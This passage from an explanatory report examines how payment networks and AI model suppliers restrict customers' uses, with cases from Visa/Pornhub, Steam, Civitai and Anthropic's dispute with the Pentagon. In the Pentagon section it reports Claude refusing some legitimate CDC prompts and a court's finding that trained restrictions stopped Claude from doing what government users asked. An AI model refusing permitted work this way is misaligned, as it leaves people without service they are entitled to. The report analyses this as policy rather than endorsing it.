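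There is little public evidence of how much illegal material the rules have prevented, and the pressure has also affected lawful businesses. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site that many sex workers use, announced that it would ban explicit content and blamed its banks. Users protested, and it reversed the decision within a week of the announcement.

### The lawsuit against Visa and MindGeek's lenders

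Serena Fleites sued MindGeek and Visa in 2021 over videos of her that had appeared on Pornhub when she was a child. Visa argued that the case would "upend the financial and payment industries", but Judge Carney let part of it continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* (2022). In September 2025 another judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed all the claims against Visa, according to Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2025).

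Fleites then amended her complaint, mainly by adding an allegation that Visa had helped MindGeek make illegal conduct less visible. In July 2026 Hsu allowed claims under federal trafficking law and California's unfair-competition law to proceed but dismissed a separate conspiracy claim for good, Payments Dive reports. Hsu wrote that Visa had "provided business advice to that merchant" on avoiding regulators' scrutiny, according to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*. Visa can still contest the allegation.

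Eleven days later Hsu dismissed the claims against Colbeck, a hedge fund that had led groups that lent to MindGeek in 2011 and 2013. Fleites argued that Colbeck must have learned of the abuse from its investigation before lending and from the reports it received afterwards. Hsu found in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that she had not identified any specific report that would have shown Colbeck that the abuse was happening. The documents from Colbeck's investigation described MindGeek's safeguards as "best-in-class". The loan agreements prohibited unlawful conduct, which made it implausible that Colbeck had secretly agreed to profit from it.

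Colbeck's conditions therefore helped it in court, although nothing in the order suggests that it ever enforced them. An AI supplier would be overreacting if it responded by writing strict terms, collecting routine reports and avoiding individual advice to deployers. Visa is alleged to have helped a merchant hide a problem, which is quite different from helping a toymaker fix its age checks. The supplier should keep a record of the advice it gives.

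### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving two online game stores, Valve's Steam and itch.io, because they sold games about rape and incest. Steam soon banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games. Itch.io hid all its adult games from its search pages while it reviewed them, including some with no sexual violence.

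Mastercard then said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with Valve's processors, not with Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against payments that could damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a network can write a vague rule, a processor can interpret it cautiously to avoid a fine, and a shop can remove more than the processor requires in order to keep its processor. The developer of a banned game then has nobody to appeal to. The same could happen to a toymaker that buys its AI model from a reseller, if the reseller interprets the AI developer's policy more strictly than the AI developer would.

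### Civitai

A host, an investor and a card processor each influenced Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models that lost its card processor in 2025. The models include small add-ons that let a larger model draw a particular style, character or real person. Civitai also generates images for its users, who pay with credits called Buzz.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 models on Civitai labelled "celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Civitai restricted how these models could be used. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that some pages where users requested images of a real person carried a notice permitting only "worksafe", non-commercial images. But the news site 404 Media repeatedly reported that people used the models to make sexual images without consent. Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, replied in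 Goldman's *I interviewed the founder of Civitai* that the vast majority of users were hobbyists and that many of the accusations were misleading.

The first to act was OctoML, the host that ran Civitai's image generator on servers rented from Amazon. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that OctoML knew some users were creating sexual images of real people, and that the site was producing images that could count as child pornography. According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, OctoML at first planned to keep Civitai as a customer and add safeguards, but ended the contract within days. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how Civitai looked for a new host and told its users to complain to OctoML. Civitai still had a working image generator in 2025, so losing OctoML did not force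 it to give up the service.

The investor, Andreessen Horowitz, had put in about $5 million, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023). The firm did not reply when 404 Media asked about the investment in 2023. It may have raised concerns privately, but there is no public sign that it took any action or attached safety conditions to its money.

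Payment companies had tolerated Civitai for years. 404 Media reported that Stripe processed its payments in 2023 while refusing to serve sex workers. According to Civitai (2025), processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose card payments. Civitai tightened its rules that spring, but its processor left anyway on May 22, a day earlier than planned. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, Civitai said it had needed the new rules just to begin talks with processors that specialise in risky businesses.

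That month Civitai also banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies as well as new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The payment companies were not solely responsible for the ban, but they probably achieved more than the host or the investor did.

Losing card payments hurt Civitai but did not close it. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Civitai accepted gift cards and cryptocurrency, and kept lawful adult content on its main site. In October it opened a separate site without adult content, where customers can pay by card.

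Civitai said the processors wanted all sexual images removed, including drawings of invented adults, and had no interest in better moderation. They did not ask Civitai to check whether real people had consented. A requirement about Civitai's practices, like Mastercard's rule on consent, would have dealt with the harm more directly and given Civitai a way to keep its card payments by becoming more careful.

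After Civitai announced its ban on models of real people, users saved copies and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the celebrity models in the earlier count. *Monet* (2026) cites a guide to finding deleted Civitai models that was on another image site, SeaArt, in 2026. But payment processors could also put pressure on Civitai's competitors, and such pressure led Tensor.Art to restrict sexual and celebrity models in July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

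A model supplier's ban had much less effect. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of many of its image models. Civitai said in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove fewer than 6,000 images and stop running 563 models based on Stability's, though people could still download them. People could also keep using two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, for adult images, because the change did not apply to them.

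### De-risking and fair access to banking

Payment companies often find it cheaper to refuse a whole class of customers than to check each one, a practice called de-risking. GoDaddy won't process payments for businesses that sell hemp products or for online sellers of e-cigarettes, even if they operate lawfully. In 2013 Barclays told most of the money-transfer firms it served in Britain that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, a major channel for money that Somalis abroad sent to their families, went to court to keep its account.

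A model supplier could face the same calculation. In the earlier example, reviewing 400 makers of children's products at $500 each cost $200,000. If they pay an average of $300 a year for the model, they bring in $120,000, and the supplier saves money by banning them. If they pay an average of $30,000, they bring in $12 million, and the supplier can afford the reviews. De-risking therefore hurts small companies most, whether or not they are careful.

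Governments can also encourage banks to drop customers. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The department issued more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. Separately, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of high-risk merchant types that included both Ponzi schemes and lawful businesses such as gun shops and payday lenders. Critics in Congress said officials were using the threat of investigation to cut off industries they disliked. Internal reviewers largely rejected that accusation, though the FDIC's inspector general found that some staff had tried to discourage banks from serving payday lenders. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

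President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directs bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise a bank for serving a customer. It also directs them to look for banks that have refused people because of their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise those banks where the law allows. Banks can still turn down a customer after an objective, individual assessment of risk.

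The order doesn't apply to AI suppliers. A similar rule for them could prohibit Google's ban on children's products, since making a chatbot toy is lawful, but would let Google refuse a toymaker whose toy had failed a safety test. It would favour requirements on deployers' safety practices over blanket bans. But suppliers would have to pay for individual assessments, and would probably charge small deployers more to cover the cost.

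### What made payment rules work

Card networks had the most success against pirated software. The rule was clear, and a single purchase could prove a violation. The company whose software was pirated had lost sales, so it was willing to keep making test purchases and filing complaints for months. Any new bank that took on the seller risked a fine, and the seller could wait weeks for an account.

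AI suppliers have the cheap test, but they mostly lack a complainant like the software company. PIRG publishes a toy report once a year and earns nothing from getting an unsafe toy off the market. Suppliers could pay independent testers to keep checking the products that worry them most. They could also make the test more useful by giving consumer groups a way to report a product, tracing the product to an account and answering within a fixed time.

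Payment networks can fine any bank in their system because every bank needs them. An AI supplier that bans a deployer can't make replacement models hard to get, and an ordinary contract won't make a competing supplier pay for accepting that deployer. Only a government could impose a comparable penalty on developers, resellers and the hosts of open-weight models.

Even with these advantages, payment networks struggle to enforce a long list of practices that merchants carry out in private. A model supplier with less power should start with a few practices that an outsider can test. Before asking deployers for proof of good risk management, it could check whether a toy refuses to tell a child where the matches are, or whether an app lets in someone who claims to be 14.

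## Who should set the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for every lawful purpose. The department had more options than a toymaker, which can usually only accept a supplier's terms or leave. It ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems and also labelled the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since reached different conclusions about whether it could do that.

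### Two bans and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic relaxed its usual policy for military customers. Anthropic allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

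Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone told it. The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say in the matter.

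In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

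On January 9, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

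Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on March 3, and later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The negotiations continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary handling them, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

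### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
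| What the department may do | Exclude a company from supplying its national security systems | Exclude a company from its contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

Judge Lin, in California, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two bans had been in force for two years without anyone at the department calling them a security risk. Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first, and that § 3252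 is aimed at covert sabotage rather than open arguments about contract terms.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government produced no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Claude runs on the department's systems as a fixed model that Anthropic can't alter or shut down, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that Judge Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic and cancelled the § 3252 designation.

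The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during an active conflict.

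In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The court found no retaliation. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won military work, and that the department acted against it only when it rejected a contract term.

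Judge Lin had read similar evidence differently. The government repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. As for the military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor, but Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it.

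The appeals court also applied a broader statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product. She did not decide the First Amendment question.

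Henderson's reading seems better because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713, though it had earlier written "an adversary" in § 3252. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

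On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the § 4713 designation stands. In the spring, JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained that contractors could not use Claude in the department work the designation covers, but could do other business with Anthropic.

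### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Lawfare reports that xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model with no restrictions.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the day after Hegseth's announcement. The company said the agreement set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it published was weaker. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite department policy. The limit on surveillance covers only "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information", which could allow monitoring that has some constraint or uses information that isn't private.

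Such terms add little to "any lawful use", since they mostly require the department to follow rules it already has. They might still give OpenAI grounds to end the contract if the department broke those rules. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though OpenAI, a competitor, had just won the work his company lost.

With these alternatives available, Anthropic's bans could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but not other companies' models. The Pentagon was in much the same position as a toymaker that can connect its toy to another company's model.

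### Refusing, leaving and penalising

The dispute raises three separate questions: whether a supplier may refuse a customer's terms, whether the customer may then switch to another supplier, and whether the state may penalise the supplier for refusing.

There is little disagreement about the first. Neither court ordered Anthropic to accept the department's terms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). The Defense Production Act could be an exception, but Hegseth only threatened to use it.

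Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that the Constitution would limit even that. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create websites for same-sex weddings. By the same reasoning, Özden argues, the government can't force Anthropic to create a model that would carry out mass surveillance. This argument applies only if the department needs a new model. If the bans existed only in the contract, as Judge Lin found, the department could have ignored them and kept using the Claude it already had. If Claude's training would make it refuse, Özden's argument is stronger, but so is the appeals court's worry about a model that stops working mid-task.

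Judge Lin wrote that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, and her earlier injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. The department could also tell its contractors not to build Claude into the systems they make for it. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

The courts disagreed on the third question. One way to tell a penalty from a lost sale is to compare the value of the contract with the total loss. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least 20 times as much. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated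 with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was plainly a penalty, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The § 4713 exclusion is harder to classify. It covers only work for the department, so it resembles a customer's decision about what to buy. But the department made that decision under a law against sabotage. It also attached a label that it didn't need just to change suppliers, and that other customers would take as a warning.

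If the majority's reading stands, any AI supplier that enforces a use restriction against the department could face the same treatment. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The public would then hear less about what the military wants AI to do.

### Knowledge, mandate and self-interest

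The dispute is an extreme case of the more general question of whether private companies should decide what their customers may do with AI.

One argument for letting suppliers set the limits is that they know their models best. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That is a good reason for the ban on autonomous warfare, because a supplier that knows its model sometimes misreads images should not let it choose targets. It is a weaker reason for the ban on surveillance, because engineers have no special knowledge of how closely a government should watch its citizens.

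The department can reply that it knows its own missions and tests the models itself. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the supplier can't fully predict its model, the department may doubt the supplier's judgement too, but that unpredictability is also a reason to keep the model away from weapons.

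Suppliers can also act sooner than legislatures and cover gaps in the law. A promise to use a model only lawfully protects people no better than the law does. Suppose an agency may lawfully collect a city's camera footage and buy records of where residents' phones have been. Combining them by hand for every resident might take thousands of analysts, so the agency could do it for only a few suspects. A model could do it for everyone, without any change in the law.

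Opponents, including Trump and Hegseth, reply that filling such gaps is the job of elected representatives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He had some basis for the charge. No officer should have to call a software company during an attack, and Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a ban.

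Anthropic's best answer is that it claimed only to decide what it would sell, not what the military may do. The department could buy from someone else, and Congress could settle the matter in favour of either side. "Any lawful use" was one cabinet secretary's instruction, which voters had approved no more directly than Anthropic's terms.

This answer depends on the customer being able to switch to another supplier. If the four companies that sell the best closed models all adopted the same two bans, the military could no longer avoid the bans by switching, and the companies' boards would in effect be setting defence policy. Common terms are therefore more effective than one company's terms but harder to justify. The case for having a legislature write a rule, rather than private companies, gets stronger as the rule becomes harder to avoid.

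Freedom of contract also helps some customers more than others. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive for months and got most of the restrictions removed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got help when Claude refused its prompts. A small university laboratory with the same problem would probably fill in a form and wait. It could switch to an open-weight model, but that model might not be good enough for its research.

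Suppliers may also write rules that suit themselves. Many already forbid customers to build competing products, which does not make anyone safer. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) calls Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos model with selected organisations, a "cartel", and warns that large AI companies could cite safety to exclude smaller ones. The article still considers waiting for Congress and the regulators far worse. The two military bans are easier to defend than most supplier rules, because Anthropic lost a large customer over them. They may have improved its reputation with other customers and with staff, but a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to have chosen this dispute.

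### When a critical service stops

The D.C. Circuit was most worried about reliability. Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model can become unavailable because it refuses a task or because the supplier withdraws it. Testing in realistic scenarios should find many refusals in advance, though not all. Anthropic could not suddenly withdraw a model already running on the department's systems, but it could decline to supply the next one.

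Most customers are more exposed because they reach the model through an API. Suppose a hospital uses Claude to sort urgent messages from patients, and would need 90 days to choose a replacement, test it and train staff. Anthropic's ordinary terms let the company end a contract on 30 days' notice, so the hospital could be without the service for 60 days. If Anthropic suspended the service for a suspected breach, the gap could last the full 90 days.

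A contract for a critical service should give the customer enough time to move. Trump and Hegseth themselves allowed up to six months for replacing Claude. But a harmful use could continue throughout a long notice period. The supplier can avoid this by immediately stopping only the forbidden use, much as Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit and left its other contracts with the defence ministry in place. That is harder when the same model does both permitted and forbidden work and the supplier can't see the prompts. The customer would then have to separate the two and let someone verify that it had done so.

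Governments can interrupt a service just as abruptly, as the US government did in June 2026 with its export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious", partly because the government used export controls to stop Americans from using an American model at home. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, adds that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company had to suspend its own access. A hospital that depends on one model needs a tested replacement because either its supplier or its government could cut off access.

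### Law in place of private terms

Legislatures could take these decisions away from suppliers by regulating deployers directly. They could also require suppliers to check their customers, while limiting how suppliers use that power.

| | Supplier's own terms | Direct regulation of deployers | Required checks with a right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The supplier | The legislature | The legislature, with details left to suppliers |
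| Can a deployer escape it by switching models? | Yes | No | Only to a model with no supplier that the law covers |
| Who looks for breaches | The supplier, if it chooses to | A regulator | The supplier, with a regulator checking its work |
| What a wrongly accused deployer can do | Ask the supplier to reconsider | Go to court | Appeal to an independent body |
| Main weakness | No public mandate | Slow to pass, and too many deployers to inspect | Costly for suppliers, which may drop small customers |

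Direct regulation is the best answer to the objection about democracy. A law requiring age checks and safety tests for chatbot toys would apply to every toymaker, including one that runs an open-weight model on its own server. Congress could also forbid the military to let any AI model attack people without human approval, so that no supplier would lose a contract for insisting on that approval. But a regulator would struggle to inspect thousands of small companies. A legislature may never act, and it may be reluctant to restrict its country's armed forces when rival countries have no such limits.

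Required checks would use information that suppliers can already see, and most parts of a law requiring them have precedents. The EU's AI Act makes the largest model developers look for systemic risks, some of which come from what customers do. Germany's supply chain law, as adopted in 2021, made large companies look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, set up a complaints procedure, and end a business relationship only as a last resort. A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give most business users reasons and 30 days' notice before terminating their service. A law could combine these duties by requiring AI suppliers to check high-risk deployers, tell them what is wrong, give them time to fix it unless the danger is immediate, and let an independent body review a suspension.

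Appeals would also make suppliers' threats more effective by lowering q, the risk of a wrongful cut-off in the deterrence model. Suppose a toymaker's safety work costs $200,000 a year and a cut-off would cost it $2 million (L). Its risk of being cut off is 20% if it skips the work (p) and 12% if it complies (q). Complying reduces its expected losses by (p − q) × L, or $160,000, which is less than the work costs, so it would do better to skip the work. If quick appeals reversed half of the wrongful cut-offs before they did any damage, q would fall to 6%, and complying would save $280,000, enough to justify the work. The appeal body would have to be accurate, because reinstating careless toymakers would lower p as well.

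Legislators would also have to decide whether suppliers may add limits of their own. If the law sets only minimum limits, Anthropic could keep its two bans. If it requires suppliers to serve every lawful use, it would extend Hegseth's term to all customers. That would go further than the 2025 order on fair access to banking, which still lets banks turn down a customer after an individual assessment. A duty to serve every lawful use is easier to justify for a cloud host that a whole region's hospitals depend on than for one of several companies selling similar models.

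A right of appeal would not have resolved the Pentagon dispute. An appeal body can decide whether a supplier applied its terms correctly, but the department objected to the terms themselves. Congress could pass a law deciding whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous attacks. Without one, the limits depend on department policy, which the secretary can change, and on which suppliers are willing to sell.
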